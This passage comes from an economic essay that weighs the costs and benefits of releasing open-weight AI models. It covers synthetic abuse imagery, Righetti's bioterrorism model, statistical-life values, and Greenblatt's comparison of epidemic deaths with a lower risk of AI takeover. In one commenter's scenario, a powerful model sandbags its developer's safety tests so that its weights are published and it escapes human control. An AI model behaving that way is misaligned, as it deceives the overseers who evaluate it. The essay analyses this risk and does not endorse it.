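The formula multiplies by the number of victims, so it doesn't work for wholly synthetic material, which depicts no real child. Counting images instead gives absurd results. At £89,000 each, the IWF's 6,310 images would cost about £560 million, and one offender with a fast computer could quickly double that total without harming anyone new.

Much of the counted material isn't wholly synthetic. The IWF says the AI videos it found in 2025 often showed real, recognizable children. Childlight, a research institute on child safety, therefore recommends separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered depictions of identifiable children, and material that combines the two, as EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) reports. With those categories, an analyst could apply a cost per victim to the identifiable children and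 treat the rest separately.

Wholly synthetic images have some costs that an analyst could measure, such as investigators' time. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025. At a hypothetical five minutes per file and $40 an hour, that work would have cost about $530,000. A case costs far more when a detective spends weeks searching for a child who does not exist, and a real child may wait longer for help. If the material encourages some viewers to offend, the largest cost could be additional contact abuse, which none of the counts measures.

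### Objections to any price

A more basic objection is that the monetary figure misstates how wrong the act was. The cost estimates add up consequences such as distress, lost earnings and services, so a sexual deepfake that its subject never discovers has no cost, although most people would say that its maker had wronged her. Including lost earnings also makes the cost of the same act higher when the victim would have earned more, which has nothing to do with how wrong it was.

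The benefit side has a similar problem. Users downloaded deepfake variants nearly 15 million times, and a mechanical calculation of consumer surplus would count the value they placed on their images as a benefit of the release. An analyst should give that value no standing, but for moral reasons that the calculation does not supply.

Economists reply that decision-makers often treat an unpriced harm as zero. *Mandatory Reporting Duty for Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), a Home Office impact assessment of a proposed duty to report such abuse, gives the policy a net present social value of −£57.7 million. At £89,000 per victim, and ignoring inflation, the duty would break even if it prevented about 650 cases beyond any already in the calculation. The price is crude, but policymakers can use it to judge the duty by whether it would protect that many children.

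The reply is a good reason to report the harm, but an analyst can do so without endorsing a price for it. Suppose an open image model brings £10 million a year in benefits after all other costs, and its release adds 500 child victims. The benefits exceed the harm only if the harm to each child is valued at less than £20,000. Publishing that break-even value alongside the number of children shows decision-makers, including those who would refuse the exchange at any price, what they would be accepting.

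## Expected damage from a deliberate epidemic

No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, so analysts have to estimate the probability of an attack stage by stage and take the likely death toll from natural pandemics. Righetti (2025) did this for GovAI in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* and concluded that AI able to pass two particular tests could add 12,000 deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion. That is more than 80 times Nagle and Yue's highest estimate of what open models save their users, so this item alone could determine whether a tally shows a net benefit or a net cost. But the $100 billion is the cost of AI reaching a certain level of ability, and Righetti does not estimate how much of it depends on open weights.

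### A chain of six estimates

Righetti considers a single kind of attack, in which one person or a very small group makes a known virus and releases it to start an epidemic. He leaves out states, larger organizations and other weapons, so his total covers only part of the biological risk. The model multiplies six numbers:

**Deaths a year = people × laboratory success × success outside the laboratory × willingness × spread × deaths per epidemic**

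The estimate of expected damage uses six numbers. The first is the number of people with enough education and money to try. The second is the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory, and the third is the share of those who would also get through every other stage without being stopped. The fourth, willingness, is the fraction who would seriously attempt an attack in a given year. The fifth, spread, is the chance that a released virus kills at least 10,000 people, and the sixth is how many people such an epidemic would kill.

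The first scenario assumes that, in a randomized trial, AI enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus within three months. It also assumes that a panel of judges rates the attack plans graduates write with AI's help as satisfactory. Righetti assumes that nobody has added new safeguards in response to these results. Arrows in the table show the inputs that change.

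| Input | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also succeed outside it | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The other two inputs, a 20 percent chance of spread and 2.5 million deaths, are the same for all three groups. Righetti's tables label the third row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but his results only make sense if the row is the share who would succeed.

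Before the AI scenario, 20 million graduates × 1% × 26% gives 52,000 graduates who could carry out an attack. At 0.03 attempts per million people a year, they would make 0.0016 attempts a year. All three groups together would make about 0.008 attempts a year, or about one every 120 years. A fifth of those would cause an epidemic, for an annual probability of about 0.16 percent. Righetti ran the calculation 100,000 times, drawing each input from a range, and got nearly the same answer. The next table gives his 90 percent ranges in brackets.

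| | Baseline | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 1.3% (0.17–14.63%) |
| Deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 52,000 (4,000–985,000) |
| Value of the extra deaths | | $105 billion | about $440 billion |

In the second scenario, AI or another technology also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. Righetti raises the chance of spread to 30 percent and the deaths per epidemic to 10 million. He gives dollar ranges of $10 billion to $1 trillion for the first scenario and $44 billion to $4 trillion for the second. His ranges for deaths are wider. At the same price per death, their upper ends would be $2.7 trillion and $8.6 trillion.

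Much of the increase in the first scenario comes from inputs that the two tests would not measure. If the only change is that 11 percent of graduates can make a virus, the annual probability rises to about 0.5 percent. The rest comes from Righetti's assumptions that AI would also help the other two groups, and that twice as many people without a biology PhD would try once they knew their chances had improved. The planning test has no direct effect on the result because Righetti assumes that the lower average skill of the people who now get through the laboratory stage would offset their better plans.

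Willingness is one of the inputs with the least evidence. Righetti estimated it from past incidents and from surveys of extremist beliefs, and his range for an average person spans a factor of 100. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to tell whether lack of knowledge is what stops people.

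Most of the experts Transformer interviewed worry more about skilled attackers than about novices. In Righetti's baseline, biology PhDs make about three-quarters of the attempts, but science and engineering graduates account for two-thirds of the increase in the first scenario. If AI doubled the PhDs' laboratory success and helped nobody else, the annual probability would rise only to about 0.3 percent.

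### Medians and means

Righetti calls the 2,000 deaths a year "expected", which normally means the average over all possible outcomes, but the figure is the median of his simulations. His charts mark it as the 50th percentile. Multiplying his 0.15 percent by 2.5 million gives a higher figure, 3,750.

The mean is probably higher than 3,750 too. The 0.15 percent is itself a median, while the 2.5 million is close to the mean of Righetti's range for deaths per epidemic. He mostly used lognormal distributions, which have a long tail of high values. A lognormal distribution with 5 percent of its values below 100,000 deaths and 5 percent above 10 million has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million. In general:

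**Mean = median × e^(σ²/2)**

Here σ measures how spread out the values are. If deaths per year also follow a lognormal distribution, the baseline range of 146 to 35,000 implies a σ of about 1.67 and a mean four times the median. The range for the first scenario implies nearly the same multiple.

| | Righetti's medians | Central probability × central deaths | Approximate means |
|---|---|---|---|
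| Baseline deaths a year | 2,000 | 3,750 | 8,000 |
| First scenario | 14,000 | 26,250 | 58,000 |
| Increase | 12,000 | 22,500 | 50,000 |
| Value at $8.75 million each | $105 billion | $197 billion | $435 billion |

Using the mean instead of the median raises the cost of the first scenario to about the published cost of the second. It also brings the death toll closer to AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths, part of a published tally.

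A cost-benefit tally needs the mean, which can be far from the median, as an example in Righetti's instructions to his reviewers shows. Suppose an epidemic has a 50 percent chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40 percent chance of killing 100,000 and a 10 percent chance of killing 10 million. The mean is about 1.05 million deaths (the instructions give 1.4 million), and the worst case accounts for 96 percent of it. The median is at most 100,000 and would stay the same even if the worst case killed a billion people.

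Historical data have the same heavy tail. Most of the sources that Righetti compared imply an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. The mean therefore depends on the probability an analyst assigns to an epidemic worse than any in living memory, and on whether the model caps deaths.

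The other entries in a cost-benefit tally are averages, so an analyst who adds a median damage estimate to them will understate the harm. The median is still useful on its own because it is less sensitive to guesses about extreme cases and shows what middling assumptions imply.

### The price of a death

Righetti converts deaths into dollars with the value of a statistical life (VSL):

**VSL = what a person would pay for a small cut in risk ÷ the size of the cut**

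Economists often estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from wages, because dangerous jobs tend to pay more than similar safe ones. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying in a year in return for $875 more pay. On average, the added risk will kill one of them, and together they receive $8.75 million, which is the VSL. Others survey people about what they would pay for a safer product or cleaner air. Neither method measures what anyone would pay to avoid certain death, or what a particular person's life is worth.

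Estimates of the value of a statistical life vary widely even within rich countries. Righetti cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Banzhaf with a central value of $7 million and a 90 percent range of $2.4 million to $11.2 million. Righetti started from about $7 million in 2020, the middle of the range most US agencies use, and adjusted it for inflation to get $8.75 million.

People with less money can pay less for safety, so values based on worldwide incomes are much lower. Righetti's appendix lists several alternatives, and the choice among them changes the result by a factor of almost seven.

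| Value per death | Basis | First scenario (12,000 extra deaths) | Second scenario (50,000 extra deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.75 million | US agencies | $105 billion | $438 billion |
| $3 million | $100,000 for each of 30 lost years of life | $36 billion | $150 billion |
| $1.5 million | Four times average world consumption for each of 30 years | $18 billion | $75 billion |
| $1.3 million | Scaled to incomes worldwide | $16 billion | $65 billion |

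The appendix marks the $3 million value as preferred, although the headline results use $8.75 million. Righetti says lower values are defensible for a worldwide estimate, and he reports deaths separately because the choice is partly a moral one. A single value counts all deaths equally, while a value that varies with income counts a death in a poor country for less. Many people would find that repugnant, but the lower value is closer to what people there could pay to reduce the risk.

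Most of the 12,000 deaths would also be outside the United States. Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population, and if they suffered the same share of the deaths, a tally limited to US residents would count about 500, worth some $4 billion. An analyst who prices deaths worldwide at the American value and then compares the total with benefits to American firms is counting harms globally but benefits only nationally.

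The VSL suits this risk well in one respect, because it measures small payments for small reductions in risk. Spread over 8.2 billion people, 12,000 deaths a year is an individual annual risk of about 1 in 700,000, and $105 billion is about $13 per person per year.

A pandemic also does harm that a price per death leaves out. Survivors may be ill for years, children miss school, and businesses close. Righetti estimates the economic loss at $570,000 per death, based on an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people and costs 1.3 percent of the world's yearly output. His headline figures exclude this loss, which would add only about $7 billion to the first scenario. With a VSL of $1.3 million, the same loss would raise the total by 44 percent. Some of the loss would also fall on poor countries, where losing a given number of dollars does more harm.

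The calculation treats one epidemic that kills 2.5 million people as no worse than 2.5 million separate accidental deaths. Hospitals can cope with accidents spread over many years, but during a pandemic they may have to turn away patients with other illnesses. Many people would probably pay extra to avoid a single disaster, but the value of a statistical life (VSL) is not designed to measure that.

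### Harm thresholds in law and company policy

AI laws and company policies also use both deaths and dollars to define a catastrophe. California's SB 53 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Dividing the dollar threshold by the casualty threshold gives a rough exchange rate of $20 million per death or serious injury.

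| Source | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025 version) | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | About $100 million |

New York has since amended its act to follow California's law more closely. California's figures would give New York the same exchange rate of $20 million. The rate for OpenAI assumes that "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" start with the same digit, as in 2,000 people and $200 billion.

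All three rates are higher than Righetti's $8.75 million per death, even though they count serious injuries together with deaths. But none of these texts sets a price on a life. An incident qualifies if it reaches either threshold, and the drafters may have chosen both numbers because they sounded large. At $8.75 million per death, 50 deaths would equal about $440 million of damage, so California's law would treat deaths as catastrophic at a lower total cost than property damage.

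Righetti writes that his first scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which he describes in his summary as $100 billion. The scenario's 12,000 extra deaths meet the definition's threshold of thousands, but its $105 billion falls short of the threshold of hundreds of billions. His figures are also yearly averages, while the definition describes an actual harm. Any epidemic in his model, even one that happened without help from AI, would kill at least 10,000 people and so meet the definition. Such thresholds show which events are treated as serious under a law or company policy, but a cost-benefit analysis also needs the probability of those events.

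### What the reviewers thought

Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) to replace the inputs to his model with their own, and let them give a final answer that differed from the model's output. He paid each expert $1,000 and each superforecaster $400, and suggested they spend about five hours on the task. All 11 had read a draft with his reasoning and later saw one another's answers, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than 11 independent estimates would be.

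| Median estimate | Baseline deaths a year | First scenario | Increase | At $8.75 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 2,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 | $105 billion |
| All 11 reviewers | 2,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 | $53 billion |
| The six experts | 5,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 | $18 billion |

Righetti describes the reviewers' results as similar to his own, and the totals are. Their 90 percent ranges are so wide that the differences look small. For the first scenario, the experts' range runs from 500 to 550,000 deaths a year. But a cost-benefit analysis uses the increase rather than the total, and the experts' increase is a sixth of his.

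The experts' figures also look inconsistent. Their median probability of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent a year, while their median for deaths rose by only 40 percent. This can happen because each median may come from a different person. Suppose three experts expect 1,000, 5,000 and 100,000 deaths at baseline, and 6,000, 7,000 and 300,000 in the scenario. The median rises by 2,000, but two of the three expect a larger increase, and the median increase is 5,000. With so few experts, the $18 billion is only a rough guide to what they believe AI would add.

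For the second scenario, the experts' median was 68,000 deaths a year, higher than Righetti's 52,000. They seem to have worried more about attackers finding worse viruses than about many more people being able to make known ones.

One reviewer did not believe that AI could solve a lone attacker's technical problems, while another expected AI to increase the danger more than the other reviewers did. Several thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to turn to terrorism, but others argued the opposite. One reviewer expected trained biologists to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as other graduates, but Righetti's model uses the same death toll for both. If the model used that reviewer's estimate, most of the expected deaths would come from people who already have the skills, and helping novices would add much less.

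### From an AI ability to open weights

Righetti compares a world in which AI has passed his tests with one in which it has not. To estimate the cost of releasing a model's weights, an analyst also has to know whether the model can pass those tests, how many attackers could get the same help from closed models, and whether an equally capable open model already exists. If the formula for cyberattacks were applied here, U would be $105 billion, and the release would add U × (A_open − A_closed) to the expected damage.

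The largest public trial so far found little sign that the AI models of mid-2025 could help novices make a virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to do a series of harmless tasks that stand in for making a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models. The companies' safety filters were switched off, which makes the trial more relevant to open weights, since anyone can remove an open model's safeguards.

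In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the other group. With so few successes, the true effect could range from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. Even the top of that range is below the 10-point rise in Righetti's first test, although the tasks and the time allowed were different. The AI group got further through the intermediate stages. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

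The trial is a good reason to distrust estimates based only on written tests, on which AI already did very well. But the AI group's lack of success was partly due to the models' mistakes, and newer models are much more capable, so the result is weak evidence about a model released now.

Forecasters had expected AI to help much more than it did. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts before the results came out. Their median forecast was that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would succeed. Those who answered a second survey after learning the results lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

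Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters for their estimate if a later trial found success rates of 25 percent with AI and 5 percent without. The median risk was then 0.7 percent, a little over twice their estimate if AI made no difference. Righetti's first scenario assumes half as large a rise in laboratory success, plus better planning, yet the risk increases sevenfold. The two estimates cover different events. The forecasters included laboratory accidents, which AI help for novices would hardly affect, and counted only outbreaks with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Even so, the difference suggests that the forecasters saw laboratory skill as less of an obstacle than Righetti does, or expected other obstacles to stop more of the newly capable attackers.

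*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to estimating how much epidemic risk closed weights would prevent. In it, 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. It fell back to 0.4 percent if a package of safeguards was also in place.

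The package would therefore remove 0.85 of the 0.95 points that AI added, or about 89 percent. That reduction would be worth $94 billion a year if applied to Righetti's first scenario. But the package combined two requirements, according to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey. Leading models had to have closed weights and protection against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and companies that sell synthetic genetic material had to check their customers and orders.

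Governments could require those checks whether or not developers released weights, so an analyst can't credit closed weights with the whole 89 percent. If the checks alone would remove 60 percent of the added risk, for example, closed weights and their accompanying protections would account for at most another 29 percent, or about $30 billion. The survey also combined closed weights with working protections, which some closed models lack.

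The survey's experts expected the risk to reach 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, which most thought would not happen until after 2030. Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched such a team by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecasts implied that the risk was already five times its baseline. The later trial with novices is a reason to doubt that, because it shows that an AI with a high score on such a test may be of little help to a beginner in a real laboratory.

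Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it examined whether an equally capable open model was already available. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-equipped attacker might. The modified model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both areas. It might be slightly more capable in biology than other open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, another open model already scored as well or nearly as well.

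This is closer to a marginal effect than anything in Righetti's scenarios, because it compares the new weights with what attackers could already get. If another open model offers the same help, A_closed is close to A_open and the release adds almost nothing. OpenAI had an interest in finding that gpt-oss was safe to release, but it did test a version with the safeguards removed, a step that a developer could easily have skipped.

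Test scores alone are not enough to estimate the dollar figure. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release of gpt-oss might add marginally to biological ability, and even a marginal increase can have a large expected cost when the possible damage is so large. If gpt-oss added one-hundredth of the risk in Righetti's first scenario, the expected cost would be about $1 billion a year, near the top of the range for what all open models together save their users. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise by only 0.009 percentage points, which is far too small to detect by comparing test scores.

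## A published tally that sets harms against benefits

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025) appears to be the only published attempt to weigh the harms and benefits of open weights in dollars. The main cost it counts is deaths from engineered epidemics. Greenblatt estimated that releasing sufficiently capable models would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubted that the economic benefits came close to that, but still concluded that such releases would probably do more good than harm, because open weights might make it less likely that AI takes control of the world from people, a benefit he did not put in dollars.

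### The counterfactual

The estimate applies to models above a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had just announced that it could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, mainly because of biological weapons. Greenblatt thought other companies had such models or soon would.

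Greenblatt compared a world in which developers release the weights of models this capable with one in which nobody does and closed models have high-quality safeguards against helping with bioweapons. The 100,000 deaths are therefore the effect of all such releases, not of any single one. The comparison also assumes that closed models are better protected than they were at the time. Greenblatt thought it plausible that OpenAI's o3, which had no such safeguards, was already above the threshold. If half of the people who would misuse an open model could get the same help from a badly protected closed one, the releases would add 50,000 deaths instead of 100,000.

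### From deaths to dollars

Greenblatt's example of a lethal pandemic was Covid-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thought open weights would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". The right-hand column is calculated with exactly 0.1 percent, and the last row with an assumed world output of $110 trillion a year.

| Step | Greenblatt's figures | With exactly 0.1% a year |
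|---|---|---|
| Deaths in one pandemic | 30 million | 30 million |
| Added probability each year | somewhat more than 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Added deaths a year | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Cost at $1 million a death | $100 billion | $30 billion |
| Cost at $10 million a death | $1 trillion | $300 billion |
| Cost as a share of world output | about 0.1–1% | about 0.03–0.3% |

To get 100,000 deaths from pandemics of this size, the added probability would have to be 0.33 percent a year, which is high for "somewhat more than 0.1%". The probability could stay at 0.1 percent if the average pandemic killed 100 million people. Greenblatt says that the distribution of deaths has a heavy tail, and that one widely reported attack might inspire others, as mass shootings do. Either effect could account for the remaining 70,000 deaths, but he doesn't say how much each contributes.

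The commenters did not resolve the discrepancy either. In the LessWrong discussion of *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, one reader thought 0.1 percent was too low and asked how Greenblatt had arrived at it, but Greenblatt seems not to have given a derivation. In a footnote, he says he understands his estimate to be similar to those of experts in the field. When a reader on the EA Forum asked about formal models, Greenblatt replied that some existed, with estimates from expert surveys, but that he thought they were not yet public.

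The Forecasting Research Institute published an expert survey soon afterwards that can be used for a rough check. Its experts expected the yearly risk to rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. At Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that increase comes to 30,000 deaths a year. The average epidemic would have to kill about 8.3 million people to reach Greenblatt's 100,000. Both numbers are higher than the 12,000 extra deaths in Righetti's first scenario. The figures are uncertain enough to be compatible, though only Greenblatt's concerns open weights.

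The price of $1 million to $10 million a death is meant to include a pandemic's wider economic damage. This range is reasonable for a worldwide tally because it spans most of the values that Righetti considered. Greenblatt doubts that openness could raise GDP by 0.1 to 1 percent compared with offering the same models only as closed services. Nagle and Yue's highest estimate of what open models save their users, $1.23 billion a year, is about 1 percent of the lowest cost in Greenblatt's range. Even 30,000 deaths at $1 million each would cost 24 times those savings. Excluding the effect on takeover risk, his tally shows a large net cost.

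### The value of a slightly lower takeover risk

Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent. He also expects AI to kill perhaps 20 percent of people on average, through takeover and other causes. With a world population of 8.2 billion, that is about 1.64 billion expected deaths. The reduction in this risk that would offset the epidemic deaths is:

**100,000 ÷ 1.64 billion = 0.006%**

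If all of the expected deaths came from takeover, lowering its probability from 30 percent to 29.998 percent would be enough. The dollar value assigned to a death doesn't affect this result, because it applies equally to harms and benefits. Someone who expected AI to kill 0.02 percent of people, a thousandth of Greenblatt's figure, would need a 6 percent relative reduction.

However, this comparison sets epidemic deaths that recur every year against a takeover that would happen once. If these open models were in use for five years before better defences removed the danger, they would cause 500,000 deaths, and the break-even reduction would be 0.03 percent, which is still tiny.

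Greenblatt gives two reasons to expect a reduction. Researchers outside the AI companies can retrain an open model however they like, study a version that never refuses, and examine its internal workings, which helps them make AI safer. Open models also make more people aware of what AI can do and how it might go wrong. He thinks this awareness would also help against other dangers, such as a small group using AI to seize power.

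Greenblatt does not estimate the size of either effect, and he acknowledges that openness could also increase the risk by helping outside researchers build more capable AI. If safety research lowered expected deaths from AI by 0.02 percent and faster progress raised them by 0.015 percent, the net effect would be to save 82,000 lives, fewer than the epidemics would kill in one year. If faster progress raised them by only 0.01 percent, the net effect would be 164,000 lives saved, and the release would be worthwhile. Nobody can measure the effect of open weights on takeover risk to a hundredth of a percent, or even be sure of its direction. The verdict therefore depends far more on his judgement about AI safety research than on his epidemic estimate.

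The case for release is weaker if there are other ways to get the same benefits. As Greenblatt says, open weights would be much less valuable if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. A company could let selected researchers retrain a model and inspect its workings without publishing the weights. Closed chatbots also show the public what AI can do, so open weights probably add less to public awareness than to research.

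An analyst could estimate this benefit in dollars by starting from the Stanford economist Jones (2025), who considers how much to spend on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head in the United States. Avoiding a 20 percent risk would be worth $2 million, which very few people could pay, so this method cannot price all of Greenblatt's risk. It works better for small changes. Saving 100,000 lives out of 8.2 billion lowers each person's risk by about 0.0012 percentage points, which is worth about $120 at the same value per life. Jones suggests that spending 5 percent of GDP a year on reducing catastrophic risk could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is, but nobody has estimated that effectiveness for open weights.

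### Disputes over research and terrorism

One LessWrong commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's large V3 and R1 models and mostly worked with far smaller ones of 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. The commenter argued that small models will become able to help with bioterrorism later than large ones, and that developers lose less by removing biological data from small models' training, since customers who need that knowledge prefer a large model anyway. Someone, apparently Greenblatt, replied that people did use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and would increasingly use somewhat larger ones, but also saw a substantial chance that further open releases would hardly matter.

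This objection seriously weakens the argument for releasing the largest models. If researchers can do most of their work on small models, developers could publish those and keep the most dangerous ones closed. A general argument that openness helps is no substitute for estimating what each release adds to safety research.

Another commenter doubted that many terrorists want to kill as many people as possible. The security writer Bruce Schneier once ran a contest for plots in which terrorists do great damage with few resources. Readers thought of plenty, but real terrorists rarely attempt anything like them. In the discussion below *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of terrorists with that aim reduces the risk substantially, but replied that his low probabilities require only a few slightly competent attempts. The historical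 record can't settle this, because even if the chance of a terrorist-caused pandemic had been 0.33 percent a year, there would be an 85 percent chance of seeing none in 50 years.

On the EA Forum, Vasco Grilo compared the estimate with deaths from all epidemics. By his calculation, epidemics killed an average of 0.0287 percent of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023, or 2.36 million people a year at today's population. An extra 100,000 deaths would be an increase of 4.24 percent. Grilo had little idea whether that was too high or too low. The comparison doesn't help much to decide, because the past deaths came almost entirely from natural outbreaks, though it does show that the death toll is within the range of historical experience. An extra 100,000 deaths would be a very large increase over the roughly 8,000 a year implied by the mean of Righetti's baseline for lone attackers.

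Three further comments concern the takeover term. One reader suggested that a surge in bioterrorism might make governments and the public worse at decisions just when they need to handle advanced AI well, as seemed to happen after Covid-19. The same reader added that a country such as North Korea probably can't build a leading model but might be able to retrain one for dangerous purposes. Another reader imagined a powerful model deliberately doing badly in its developer's safety tests. The developer would then publish the weights, and the model could spread out of human control. In each case, open weights would increase the risk of takeover, and because takeover involves so many expected deaths, even a very small increase would add more expected deaths than the epidemics.

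### Neither for nor against

Greenblatt thinks the benefits probably exceed the costs, but he does not campaign for release. He calls release "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a future risk. He thinks a company that released such a model would be acting unilaterally and aggressively unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision. But he also thinks people who mainly fear a takeover should not campaign against release, because they would be opposing something that probably helps their cause and making enemies of open-weight supporters.

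He does want developers to test for the danger and reduce it. He guesses that filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk from an open model by a factor of two or three, although terrorists could later train the model on that material. Stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA might remove most of the risk at this level of ability. Even if filtering cut the risk to a third, the remaining 33,000 deaths a year would cost at least $33 billion, so filtering alone would not make the economic benefits larger than the harm.

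Greenblatt expects open releases to become harmful once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and keep running without human help. He thinks the same, with less confidence, about models that can speed up the development of new bioweapons. He would also oppose a release that gave away important advances in AI design that rivals did not already know. But he might favour releasing even very capable models if researchers had basically solved the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. If he expected governments and companies to handle future risks competently, he would probably not accept the epidemic deaths, because open weights would then have less takeover risk to reduce.

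Some people want to oppose releases early to set a precedent for when models are more dangerous. Greenblatt thinks this would lead to big fights over a demand its supporters only half believe in. One LessWrong commenter disagreed, arguing that some people should warn against release now so that others will trust them if things go wrong.

The blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar neutral position a year later in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), without a numerical tally. He argues that governments rarely prepare for a disaster but react strongly after a small one, so AI safety advocates should save their political influence for AI takeover, which might come without warning. The median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents killed no one. AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and Alexander expects governments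 to ban open weights as soon as an AI-assisted attack kills a few people.

Alexander expects the added risk to last only until that first attack. This is too optimistic, because a ban would stop new releases but could not recall weights people already had. The median of zero is also a poor guide to an average that depends on rare pandemics. *Open Questions On Open Weights* acknowledges that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that the small warning might never come.

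### Other attempts to compare both sides

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Greenblatt roughly guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 deaths in expectation, or $2 billion to $20 billion at his earlier prices. He again thought that the long-term benefits were larger. He said his estimate of deaths would have been higher if OpenAI had been the only developer releasing weights or if the others had been at least as careful. One reader replied that the model was too weak to pose any real risk.

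*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists four kinds of benefit: outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and a broader distribution of power. It does not value them. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, does put harms and benefits into one formula, although in abstract units and not in dollars:

**Welfare = present value of (benefits − harm) − one-off losses that cannot be undone**

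Commey's model is mainly about who has to wait when a developer withholds an AI model. Skilled attackers may steal the AI model or find a substitute, while small organizations that need it for defence may be unable to do either. With Commey's illustrative inputs, 61 percent of skilled attackers and 50 percent of defenders would have a substitute after one year, so releasing the weights would give new access to the remaining 39 percent of skilled attackers and 50 percent of defenders. It would also help nearly all unskilled attackers, who have few alternatives, and the resulting harm can easily outweigh the gain to defenders.

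Commey compares four policies, first with one set of illustrative inputs and then with 2,048 combinations. The welfare figures include harm that would occur under any policy, so only the differences between the figures matter.

| Policy | Welfare, illustrative inputs | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, public release later | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
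| Closed model | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Safeguards help in Commey's cost-benefit model because they deter some unskilled attackers, even though skilled ones can remove them. The share of input combinations in which a policy comes out best depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not the probability that the policy is right. The closed model was best in 7.7 percent of combinations when Commey narrowed the ranges and in 32.3 percent when he widened them.

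The discount rate is another reason not to treat these results as a verdict on Greenblatt's argument. Commey uses 35 percent a year, so a harm five years away counts for about a sixth as much as the same harm today. An analyst who added takeover deaths at that rate would give them far less weight than Greenblatt does, because he counts a death in a future takeover the same as a death in next year's epidemic.

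## How the result changes with uncertain parameters

The simple tally here combines figures given so far, although they come from studies with different purposes. It is an illustration, not an estimate of the real balance. It includes only the value open models give their users and the deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers, and leaves out fraud, sexual imagery, cyberattacks and any effect on the risk of an AI takeover.

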